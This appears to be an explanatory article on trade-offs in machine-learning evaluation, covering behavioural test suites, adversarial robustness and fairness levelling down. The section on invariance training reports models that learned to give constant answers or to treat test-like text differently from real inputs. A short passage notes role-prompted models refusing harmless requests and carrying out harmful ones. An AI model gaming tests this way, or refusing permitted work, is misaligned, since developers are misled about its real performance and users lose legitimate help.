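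The large gain for unseen groups is less impressive than it looks because HateCheck fills the same templates with different group names. A model that has learned to recognise "I hate women" needs to learn little more to recognise "I hate immigrants". The unseen classes better represent the kinds of abuse that nobody thought to put in the test, and the extra training produced no measurable improvement on them.

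### Mixing ordinary data back in

The result of a single experiment on hate speech could be peculiar to that test. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) repeated the experiment on three other tasks, using the CheckList tests published by Ribeiro and colleagues. The models decided whether film reviews were positive, whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, and which words in a passage answered a question about it.

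The study reports a combined score, G, the harmonic mean of the score on ordinary data, s, and the share of test cases passed, t. Anyone who knows G and s can recover the pass rate:

t = G × s ÷ (2s − G)

The table shows the results for plain fine-tuning, with pass rates calculated this way. All the models trained on ordinary data first. Some then trained on test cases only, and others on test cases mixed with ordinary data.

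| | No second stage | Test cases only | Test cases and ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: accuracy | 91.7% | 82.3% | 90.8% |
| Film reviews: tests passed | 61% | 100% | 97% |
| Question pairs: accuracy | 91.3% | 89.4% | 91.8% |
| Question pairs: tests passed | 63% | 98% | 97% |
| Reading: exact answers | 84.6% | 3.8% | 83.4% |
| Reading: tests passed | 56% | 90% | 97% |

The reading model in the middle column passed 90% of its tests but could no longer do its ordinary reading task. A developer who looked only at the tests would have shipped it. The models in the last column pass nearly as many tests, or more, and lose at most about a point of ordinary performance, so there was almost nothing to gain from the damage to the reading model. On question pairs, their ordinary performance rose by half a point.

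For plain fine-tuning, it made little difference whether the developer mixed in the ordinary data from the start or brought it back in a second stage. The two-stage version was safer when combined with other techniques. Averaged over the three tasks and all eight training methods in the study, the ordinary score was 68% when the second stage used test cases alone, 76% when everything was mixed from the start, and 88% when the second stage used the mixture.

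Some of those methods were meant to prevent overfitting without using ordinary data, and their results were mixed. One freezes every layer of the model except the last. It kept the reading model at 84.1% after a second stage of training on test cases alone, but the pass rate rose only to about 70%. Another, Fish, favours changes to the model that help on several kinds of test at once. It kept the reading model at 84.0% with a pass rate of about 98%, but accuracy on film reviews still fell to 84.6%. The content of the training data mattered more than the choice of method.

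Even the mixture did little to improve behaviour that the tests leave out. On film reviews, the combined score also improved for classes of function that the model had not seen, but on reading comprehension no method in the study improved it significantly. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on such tests for now, although they found a way to do it with little damage.

### How a model learns to give one answer

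The collapse of the reading model has a simple explanation, since a constant output passes every invariance test. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained on these tests by minimising

loss = − Σ p(k) × log q(k)

where p(k) and q(k) are the probabilities that the model gives to answer k before and after the change. The right answer does not appear in the formula. A model that says "negative" with complete confidence to every review has a loss of zero, the lowest possible.

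To see whether a model would exploit this, the researchers limited the second stage of a sentiment model's training to tests that compare outputs with each other and have no answer key. The model then called 95.18% of the film reviews negative, although only 47.25% were. On the test cases that do have an answer key, it called just 0.29% negative, although 43.42% were. It had learned to give one nearly constant answer for film reviews and another for text that looked like a test.

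Some of the reading models learned a similar shortcut and answered with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. They did this on ordinary passages and on the invariance tests, but still answered the tests that had an answer key almost perfectly. The model for question pairs did not collapse, probably because most of its tests that alter a question also come with a correct answer. Labelled test cases alone did not prevent the shortcut in the reading models, so a developer who wants to train for invariance also needs to include labelled examples in the same training run that resemble the text the system will process in use.

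### Rules and roles in a prompt

Many developers now steer a language model with instructions in its prompt. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so it can't damage the model by overwriting what it knows. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, turned the functions of four test suites into 144 rules for the model. One rule was that typing errors in a question are irrelevant to the answer. The study compared prompts containing every rule with prompts that omitted the rule, or the whole class of rules, that applied to the test case.

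Models still overfitted to the rules included in the prompt, but much less than in fine-tuning. The rules improved the average results of models with 3 billion parameters or more and lowered those of smaller ones. With the rules, two of the smaller models, with 250 million and 780 million parameters, did better on the test suites but no better on ordinary data. Even for the large models, no version of the prompt beat the plain one on every task. The models tested, such as Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5, are now old. Current models probably have less of this problem, since the larger models tested used the rules better.

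Giving a model a role is a vaguer instruction, and Luz de Araujo found that its side effects are harder to predict. A role such as "lawyer" sometimes helped with legal questions, but irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour lowered performance even in the largest models he tested. Models with an assigned role were also more likely to carry out harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. Safety and usefulness therefore both got worse, although they are often described as a trade-off.

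Readers can rarely tell which change to a commercial model caused a drop in performance. Anthropic's figures, for example, show that Claude Sonnet 5 became less accurate on the BBQ questions that have an answer, but not which part of its training made it abstain so often.

### Clean and robust accuracy

For text, a better mixture of training data seems able to prevent most of the loss. Image classifiers are a harder case, and researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether a robust classifier has to be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

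The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. In ordinary training, the developer minimises the average loss L(x, y), a measure of error on image x with label y. In adversarial training, the developer minimises the average of

max L(x + δ, y)

where the maximum runs over every alteration δ that an attacker may make. In each round, the training program looks for the alteration that fools the current model most and teaches the model the right answer to that altered image. The model must therefore give up any clue that a small alteration can reverse, even a clue that works very well on photographs nobody has touched.

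Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that making a classifier robust can unavoidably reduce its accuracy. In their example, each input belongs to one of two classes, and one strong feature indicates the correct class 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero in one class and equally far below zero in the other. If there are 10,000 of them, with averages of 0.03 and −0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses this average is right more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by just 0.06 moves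 the average to the wrong side of zero, and the classifier is then wrong more than 99% of the time.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for these data. If p is the reliability of the strong feature and a classifier makes errors on a share δ of ordinary inputs (δ is now an error rate, not an alteration), then its robust accuracy is at most

p ÷ (1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Such a classifier makes errors on only 1% of inputs. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of inputs, so in at least four fifths of those the classifier has to go against it and rely on the weak features. An attacker can take an input from the other 95% and shift its weak features so that it looks exactly like one of the misleading cases. The classifier again goes against the strong feature, this time wrongly, and gets at most a fifth of these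 inputs right. A fifth of 95% is 19%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would score 95% with or without the attack, so in this invented example robustness lowers clean accuracy by about four points.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

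Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that are close enough to the boundary between two answers for a permitted alteration to push them across. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on ordinary inputs but fails on all of them under attack. One that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time in both conditions, which is the lowest error rate possible under attack in this example. Zhang and colleagues then designed a training method with an adjustable weight between the two kinds of error. At one extreme of the weight, the method produces the perfect but fragile classifier, and at the other, the useless constant one.

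In both examples, an attacker can make an input from one class look like an ordinary input from the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked real image collections and found that their classes lie too far apart for this, so neither example proves anything about photographs. They proved that a classifier for such data can be both accurate and robust. They attributed the observed losses in accuracy to training methods that do not make the classifier's output change smoothly enough or that generalise badly to new images.

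Even if a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, it may not be possible to learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems and proves that each has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and that a learning algorithm can always reach 100% accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet any learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family. Ordinary accuracy is easy because the construction contains one fragile feature that always reveals the answer. How closely photographs resemble this construction is an open question. People recognise altered photographs with little trouble, which shows that a robust solution exists for them but not how many examples a machine would need to learn it.

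The lost accuracy may also have been worth less than it seems. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the loss to shortcuts, which are clues that match the right answer in one dataset but may not in another. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them is more accurate on photos of meadows but less accurate on photos of beaches. If robust training removes only such clues, the system would have lost some of the accuracy anyway once the setting changed. A second test set from another source can show whether this is so.

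### When robust training helped

In some experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, training on images altered to fool the model raised its accuracy on unaltered images. This happened when they had few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The altered images act as extra data and discourage the model from memorising chance features of a small sample. As the researchers added more examples, the advantage shrank, and eventually the models trained on altered images became less accurate on unaltered images than those trained normally.

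Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial training to improve accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which such training normally reduces accuracy. The usual form of adversarial training lowered the accuracy of one of their medium-sized models on ordinary images from 81.7% to 78.2%. They suspected that attacked and ordinary images have different statistics, and that a single set of normalisation settings (which rescale the signals inside the network) fits neither. So they gave each kind of image its own settings during training and discarded the ones for attacked images afterwards. This method raised the accuracy of their largest standard model from 84.5% to 85.2%, and by 7 points on a set of unusually difficult photographs. However, they were trying to improve accuracy on ordinary and difficult images, not defence,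 so the result does not show that a model can resist deliberately attacked images without losing accuracy on ordinary ones.

More recent work has tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy while keeping the defence. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, trace part of this loss to features that are hard to learn from attacked images, and they use an ordinarily trained model to help the robust one learn them. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a better balance than nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Its measure of balance is the mean of clean and robust accuracy, which should be treated with care because a model with 60% clean and 30% robust accuracy has the same mean as one with 50% and 40%, and a company that seldom faces attacks would much prefer the first.

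### How much accuracy robust models give up

The broadest recent figures come from Bunzel, who compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The gaps in the table are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points. "Per pixel" means the attacker may change every pixel by a small amount, and "in total" means the change to the whole image is limited.

| Images and limit on the attack | Robust models | Gap to a model of the same or similar design | Gap to a model of exactly the same design | Gap to the best ordinary model |
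|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, in total | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| ImageNet, per pixel | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, per pixel | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |

The comparison with an ordinary model of the same design comes closest to measuring the drop in correctness caused by robust training itself, because the best ordinary models also differ in size and construction. A buyer who can choose any model may still care more about the gap to the best ordinary model, shown in the last column. A vendor could make the drop look smaller by choosing an old or mediocre model for comparison. On ImageNet, the average gap is 17.9 points to the best ordinary model but 9.5 to the median one.

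The robust model was more accurate in only two comparisons with a model of the same or similar design, both times by about 0.4 points. The loss of accuracy seems to have shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.6% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024, but some of that progress must come from better designs in general. The list contains no models released after 2024, so it can't show what the newest methods achieve. Bunzel took the accuracy of the ordinary models from published reports rather than retraining them under identical conditions, and about half of the matches are only approximate. On CIFAR-100, only 10 of the 38 models have exact matches.

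Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. As a rough guide, suppose that an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and that all errors are equally bad. If g is the loss in clean accuracy and r the accuracy of the robust model under attack, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when the share of attacked images exceeds

g ÷ (g + r)

The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary one on unaltered images but keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack, so it is more accurate overall once attackers alter about 7% of the images. The most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate and keeps 62.12% under attack, so attackers must alter about 16% of the images before it is more accurate overall. Attackers usually pick the most harmful error, which would justify a robust model at lower rates than these. But most image classifiers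 surely face far fewer attacks, and for many of them the ordinary model is the better choice.

### When a fairness fix costs nothing

The argument about images also applies to fairness. The hiring screen wrongly rejects 80 qualified people in group B and wrongly selects 80 unqualified ones. Suppose the company finds a better test of job skills and uses it to replace 40 of the wrongly selected people with 40 of the wrongly rejected. Group B's selection rate stays at 20%, its true positive rate rises from 60% to 80%, matching group A's, and overall accuracy rises from 85% to 89%. Closing the gap in true positive rates also improved accuracy because the gap consisted of errors that better information could correct.

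If the program already made the best possible use of its information, changing decisions in one group just to match the other would usually reduce accuracy. So a developer who says that fairness has to reduce accuracy is in effect saying that the system has no correctable errors left. That is a strong claim, and the developer should have to support it with evidence, as should a developer who says that fairness did not lower accuracy at all. Both need to compare results on the same task test before and after the change.

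### Comparing before and after

To check whether general correctness fell, the developer keeps a copy of the system from before the change, runs both versions on the same examples with the same settings, and counts how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. These counts give more information than the two accuracy figures, because a system that loses 50 correct answers and gains 50 others has the same accuracy as before even though 100 of its answers changed.

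The size of the test also matters. The film review test above had only 436 examples. After the mixed second stage, the number of correct answers fell from 400 to 396, which could easily be chance. After the second stage on test cases alone, it fell from 400 to 359, a drop too large to be easily explained by chance.

Testing on one dataset is not enough, because a change can harm performance on one kind of input and not on another. The HateCheck experiment also tested each model on the collection of tweets it had not trained on, and scores fell there too, so the drop was probably not a quirk of one set of labels. The second dataset should come from a different source, because an old version that relied on shortcuts, as in the example of the cow on the beach, may lose its lead there.

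The developer should then break the results down by subgroup. A one-point fall overall can come from a 20-point fall in a group that makes up 5% of the data. The breakdown should cover the usual demographic groups, the separate classes of image, and harmless inputs that resemble the new training examples. For a detector trained on HateCheck, those inputs are innocent messages with odd spelling and jokes about violence, where the new data were most likely to teach a false pattern.

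The report should show the task metric and the specification metric side by side. If it must give a single number, the harmonic mean is safer than the ordinary average. The reading model that passed 90% of its tests but answered 3.8% of real questions would average 47%, which makes it look mediocre, while its harmonic mean of 7% makes the failure clear.

Researchers seldom examine task correctness in detail. In the survey by Roth and colleagues, 62 of the 74 papers tried to improve a specification metric, and 61 reported some measure of task correctness. Only four examined that correctness more closely, by subgroup, on several test sets or through an analysis of the errors. So a reader will often find only one overall accuracy figure, measured after the change. If the vendor can't supply the earlier version's score, the next best comparison is with an ordinary system of the same design on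 the same data.

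## How was the gap between groups closed?

The hiring screen selects 80% of the qualified applicants in group A and 60% of those in group B. The company could close that gap by withdrawing a quarter of group A's offers at random. This would leave 300 qualified and 30 unqualified people selected from group A. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 60%, which satisfies equal opportunity. But nobody in group B would be better off, 100 qualified people in group A would lose their offers, and overall accuracy would drop from 85% to 80.5%.

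The company could instead make 100 more offers in group B, 40 of them to qualified people. The program then selects 160 qualified and 140 unqualified people from that group, the group's true positive rate rises to 80%, and overall accuracy is 84%. The gap is again zero. A gap metric can't distinguish between these two changes because it records only the difference between the two rates.

| | Qualified people selected, group A | Qualified people selected, group B | Gap | Total offers | Accuracy |
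|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 400 of 500 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20 points | 640 | 85% |
| Withdraw a quarter of group A's offers | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0 | 530 | 80.5% |
| Make 100 more offers in group B | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0 | 740 | 84% |
| Change the closest decisions in both groups | 360 of 500 (72%) | 144 of 200 (72%) | 0 | 622 | 84.3% |

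Withdrawing the offers is an example of levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group.

### Why the most accurate fix takes from group A

Ordinary development methods can close a gap partly by rejecting people who would otherwise have been accepted, a milder version of withdrawing offers at random. Requiring equality between groups doesn't set the level at which they should be equal, so a developer needs another rule to choose among all the programs with no gap, and that rule is usually accuracy. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains that reversing a classifier's least confident decisions reduces accuracy the least. Both groups contain such decisions, so the way to reach equality with the least loss of accuracy is to reject some people in group A who only just got in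 and accept some in group B who only just missed out.

The last row of the table shows how this could work. Suppose the 70 weakest successful candidates in group A include 40 qualified people, and the 52 strongest unsuccessful candidates in group B include 24. Reversing all these decisions brings both groups to 72%, with an accuracy of 84.3%, compared with 84% for the program that took nothing from group A. A developer who picked the most accurate program without a gap would turn away 56 more qualified people, 40 in group A and 16 in group B, to gain 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

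Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down too, even though group B gains, because group B could have reached 72% without any loss to group A. Their usage is broader than the definition above. They ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, three times on census records, equalizing a different rate each time. In every run, that rate rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off one. A sample program from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit behaved the same way. These runs don't show that the better-off group's loss was avoidable. To show that, Mittelstadt and colleagues had to build a program that raised women's selection rate to match men's without changing men's rate.

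### Experiments in which every group lost

Image classifiers can do worse than this. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested a range of published fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. Averaged over 13 labels, every existing method lowered accuracy for both men and women compared with the same kind of classifier trained normally. The gaps shrank because the group with the higher accuracy lost more. (Russell worked on both this study and the one with Mittelstadt, so they are not entirely independent.)

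Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the models. A large neural network classifies almost every training photograph correctly in both groups, which leaves no gap for a fairness method to correct. The gap appears only on new photographs. A method that uses only training photographs can still shrink that gap by making the network worse overall, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap.

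In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah trained models to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days. They applied increasingly strong penalties for differences between groups, across 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient trait. With few exceptions, stronger penalties for unequal predictions between groups of patients with the same outcome made the models worse for every group.

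Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. One raised the readmission model's AUROC for Black patients, whom the original model served badly, from 0.66 to 0.69. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.) Pfohl and his co-authors also caution that other ways of enforcing fairness might do less damage than penalties.

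These experiments are several years old, and newer ones suggest the losses are often avoidable. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared a dozen methods on seven image collections and sorted the results by whether both groups gained, one gained while the other lost, or both lost. Many of the specialized methods did not reliably beat an ordinary model with carefully chosen training settings. A combination of data augmentation techniques, which create altered copies of the training images, consistently narrowed gaps without lowering performance. In medical imaging, *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) reports modest gains with modest drawbacks. One method reduced sex bias by a median of 16.5%.

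A model can also have a small gap between groups because it performs poorly for everyone, even if nobody tried to make it fairer. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found small gaps in several models tested on chest X-rays, including the medical model MedGemma, but these models performed substantially worse overall than the best ones.

### Meta's housing ads

The best recent evidence from a system in public use comes from Meta's housing ads. In 2022, Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivers these ads. The settlement's metric compares each group's share of an ad's impressions (the times it appears on a screen) with that group's share of all impressions in the eligible audience. Because the metric uses only shares, showing an ad half as often to everyone would not change its score.

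Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads, one of each pair with Meta's correction and one without. The correction worked by the settlement's standard. In the 18 pairs that tested for racial differences, it brought the disparity from above 10% to below 10% every time. But the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%.

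Imana and colleagues then checked which groups had lost reach, using an ad for a hair product that Meta's system would normally show mostly to Black women. In four of the six pairs, the correction reduced the number of people who saw the ad in both groups compared. Six pairs of $20 ads are a small sample, and the two ads in a pair went to different audiences, so some of the differences may be chance. The average loss over all 36 pairs is firmer evidence. The loss was also avoidable, because an alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did, at a lower cost. Baumann had found the same danger in a simulation, where men saw fewer ads and women saw no more. Requiring the total number of impressions to stay the same prevented this.

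### Can levelling down be fair?

Philosophers debated levelling down long before anyone measured it in software. Strict egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself. Derek Parfit and others raised the levelling-down objection, which is that this belief implies there is something good about a change that harms some people and helps nobody. For example, if a city has public housing for only some of the people who need it, abolishing all of it would remove an inequality, and a strict egalitarian would have to count that as an improvement in at least one respect.

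Most egalitarians reply that they value other things besides equality. On this pluralist view, abolishing the housing is better in one respect but much worse overall, because people's welfare counts too. Pluralists can therefore reject the absurd policy, but this doesn't fully answer the critics, who deny that the change is better in any respect because they assume that an outcome can't be better unless it is better for somebody. An egalitarian can reject that assumption and say that justice partly concerns how people stand in relation to one another.

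Other egalitarians value equality for its effects. They argue that large inequalities make the worst-off servile and the best-off arrogant, and that both make it harder to live together as equals. On this view, levelling down is good only if it reduces these harms, and it can make them worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the city of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Access was then equal because neither group could use the pools, but the closure made the city's contempt for Black residents plain.

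Prioritarians avoid the problem by giving up equality as a goal. They think a benefit matters more when the person who receives it is worse off, so they see no reason to make a change that benefits nobody.

Mittelstadt and colleagues say that developers who minimize gaps have adopted "strict egalitarianism by default". This description is a little harsh, because most of these developers also try to preserve accuracy, which gives some weight to how well the system serves people. But accuracy is a poor measure of welfare, because it counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as one error each. Few developers would defend missing more cancers in white patients just to match the number missed in Black patients.

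Some losses to the better-off group are easier to justify. If the company has only 640 jobs, it can't make 100 more offers in group B without taking some from group A, so group A's loss makes group B's gain possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of American colleges that spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's sports and couldn't afford to raise women's funding to the same level. They also accept levelling down as a temporary protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state had settled whether same-sex couples could marry.

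Group A's loss was unnecessary if group B would keep its gain even if group A got back what it lost. This is usually true in cancer screening, because detecting a tumour in one patient doesn't stop a program from detecting one in another, unless there are too few scanners or doctors to follow up both.

Even when the number of places is fixed, equalizing true positive rates can be a bad way to share them. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 children applying for the same 100 places in a special school program, and 100 children in each district are qualified. One district keeps good records, so the program can identify all its qualified children. The other keeps none, so the program has to choose children there at random, and only about one in ten of those chosen is qualified. Equalizing true positive rates requires giving about 9 places to the first district and 91 to the second, which admits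 about 9 qualified children from each. Only about 18 of the 100 places go to qualified children, compared with about 55 if each district got 50 places.

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that this loss has no upper limit. Their alternative rule compares each group's result with the best it could have achieved with every place. Here that best is 100 qualified children in one district and 10 in the other, so the rule gives each district 50 places.

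### Minimum rates for each group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum that every group must reach, instead of a limit on the gap between groups. If the company requires a true positive rate of at least 80% in both groups, withdrawing offers from group A can't help, and the program has to make offers to more of the qualified people in group B. A developer can apply such a rule by adjusting each group's cutoff score after training and keeping the most accurate version of the program that meets the minimum.

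Somebody has to choose the minimum true positive rate, though, and a low one changes nothing. The original hiring screen, for example, already meets a minimum of 60%. A program can also meet any minimum by selecting everybody, which gives a true positive rate of 100%, so there has to be a limit on false positives too. Removing a gap this way usually lowers accuracy more than moving both groups to a rate between their original ones, as the table shows.

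Another option is to require that no group does worse than it did before. Baumann suggests combining this with equality between groups, so that the gap can't be closed by making one group worse off (levelling down). *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) proves that a training objective based on each group's improvement over its starting point cannot leave any group with a higher expected loss than before, provided the original model is among those the developer could choose. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) applies a similar idea to complaints about a system's decisions. Penalising the gap in complaint rates rewards a system for increasing complaints from the more satisfied group, but a cap on each group's rate can prevent this.

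Making sure no group ends up worse off than it started can be expensive. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), a study of environmental policy, first found the policy with the greatest total benefit on a 20% budget. Reaching a fair policy without reducing the low-poverty group's benefit below that policy's level took a budget of at least 30%, and a larger disparity remained than without this protection. There is also a moral objection when the starting point was unjust. If the 640 jobs are fixed and group A owes some of its offers to past favouritism, guaranteeing its old rate preserves the favouritism.

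### Improving the worst group's result

A developer can also ignore the gap and try to improve the result of whichever group does worst. For error rates, this means choosing the classifier that minimizes

max P(D ≠ Y | G = g)

where the maximum runs over the groups g. The same idea works for true positive rates, with the aim of raising the lowest one. Withdrawing group A's offers leaves the lowest rate at 60%, so it earns no credit, while the extra offers in group B raise it to 80%. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows that putting more weight on an objective of this kind never lowers any group's acceptance rate at the time of the decision, whereas more weight on equality can lower the better-off group's.

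Zietlow and colleagues split the photographs in CelebA into four groups by sex and by whether the label applied, then generated extra training images for whichever group the model performed worst on. With 160,000 training images, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the errors affect people.

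Such methods have worked less well on clinical data. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested several of them on five prediction tasks from three hospital databases. None consistently did better than ordinary training on all the data, either for the worst-performing group or for the others. One reason may be that outcomes are harder to predict for some groups, and giving a group more weight in training does not add information that its records lack. For example, the ordinary model for deaths in hospital had an AUROC of 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44 and 0.73 for those aged 75 to 89.

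### Better data

Zietlow and Pfohl, with their colleagues, both recommend better data for the groups that a system serves badly. Better data can correct errors without making anyone worse off, as the improved test of job skills did for the hiring screen. In another of Zietlow's experiments, adding generated images raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9% and overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Both gains were small. The gap in true positive rates also grew, from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so someone who judged by that gap would have rejected the more accurate classifier.

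Collecting the data is often the hard part. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for predicting kidney injury that used the records of 703,782 patients and still did worse for women, who made up 6.38% of the patients in its training data. A larger collection with the same imbalance might not help women much. Training a model on balanced data first and then on unbalanced data does not reliably solve the problem either. National health databases in some countries, such as Canada and France, do not record race, so nobody can check for gaps between racial groups there.

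### Reporting each group's rates

A developer who has closed a gap should report each group's rates before and after the change, not just the gap. For the hiring screen, the report should show how many qualified and unqualified people were in each group and how many of each were selected. These counts matter because rates measured on small groups are uncertain. With 200 qualified applicants, a measured rate of 60% could easily be off by 7 points in either direction.

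The earlier version should be well tuned, because Tan and colleagues found that researchers often compare their methods with poorly tuned models, which makes it easy to claim that no group lost. The report should also give the total number of offers, appointments or people reached, because in the Meta experiment the shares looked better while the total fell.

When some errors are more serious than others, error rates need to be translated into harm and benefit. For medical models, *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) recommends comparing each group's net benefit before and after a clinic starts using the model. Net benefit weighs the patients a model helps against those it sends for needless treatment. If a vendor reports only the gap between two groups, a reader can ask for both groups' rates, which the vendor needed to calculate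 the gap.

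## What happened to groups and biases the metric left out?

A report can give every rate for men and for women, before and after a change, and still fail to show that some people do badly. Suppose a company screens 400 applicants, 100 men and 100 women from each of two ethnic groups, X and Y. Its program accepts every man from group X and every woman from group Y, and rejects everyone else.

| | Group X | Group Y | Acceptance rate |
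|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Women | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Men and women have the same acceptance rate, and so do the two ethnic groups, so the program satisfies demographic parity for both traits. If half the people in each combination of gender and ethnic group are qualified, it also satisfies equalized odds for both traits. But the program rejects every woman from group X and every man from group Y.

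Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use a similar example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, but unfairness of this kind can arise without anyone intending it. For example, a developer who sets a training program to equalize rates by sex and by ethnicity separately has set no limit on how it treats combinations of the two.

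### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

Kearns and colleagues propose checking a large collection of subgroups that the auditor defines in advance from the protected traits. For selection rates, a program passes if every subgroup in the collection satisfies

(subgroup's share of all applicants) × (distance between its selection rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. Each of the four subgroups above contains a quarter of the applicants, and its rate is 50 points from the overall rate, so its value is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For men, women and each ethnic group as a whole, the value is zero.

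The formula takes account of size because no imperfect program could be fair to every conceivable subgroup. An auditor could always define the people it got wrong as a subgroup afterwards. Rates in very small subgroups are also mostly noise. But multiplying by size means that a program can treat a small minority terribly and still pass a test designed to protect subgroups. With γ at 0.005, a program passes with a 5-point gap for a tenth of the applicants, or with a 50-point gap for a hundredth of them.

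The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits produce about 59,000 subgroups if a subgroup's definition can require, exclude or ignore each trait. Collecting enough data is less of an obstacle than this suggests, because the number of people needed grows roughly with the number of traits, not the number of subgroups. Computing time is the harder problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to learning to predict the program's decisions somewhat better than chance from the protected traits alone. In the example, someone who knows only an applicant's sex or only their ethnicity can guess the decision correctly half the time, but someone who knows both is always right. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can solve this learning problem in every case, even for subgroups that are simple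 combinations of traits.

That result concerns the worst case, and on real data ordinary prediction methods often work. An auditor can train a model to predict the decisions from the protected traits, then look at the people for whom it predicts rejection. Even if the auditor finds no gap this way, one may still exist. Kearns and colleagues searched with linear regression, which can miss a pattern like the one among the 400 applicants. A regression that receives sex and ethnicity as two separate inputs gives both a weight of zero, because neither predicts the decisions alone. Adding an input for the combination reveals the pattern, but the auditor has to think of adding it.

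In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) compared two training methods on four datasets to see whether the problem arises in practice. One method equalized false positive rates for each protected trait separately, and the other equalized them across subgroups. On three datasets, the first method left considerably more unfairness between subgroups than the second. On the fourth, which covered law students, equalizing rates on single traits also produced nearly equal treatment of subgroups. A developer therefore can't tell from equal rates on single traits whether subgroups are treated equally.

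Protecting subgroups raised the error rate on some datasets. On data about violent crime in 1,994 American communities, the second method reduced the worst value of the formula from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the data, this means the gap in false positive rates fell from 26 points to less than 5. On data about school students, the method removed the measured unfairness entirely and raised the error rate by 2 points. Kearns and colleagues measured these results on the same data they used for training, so they do not show how well the method would protect new people.

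### Impact ratios and New York's audit law

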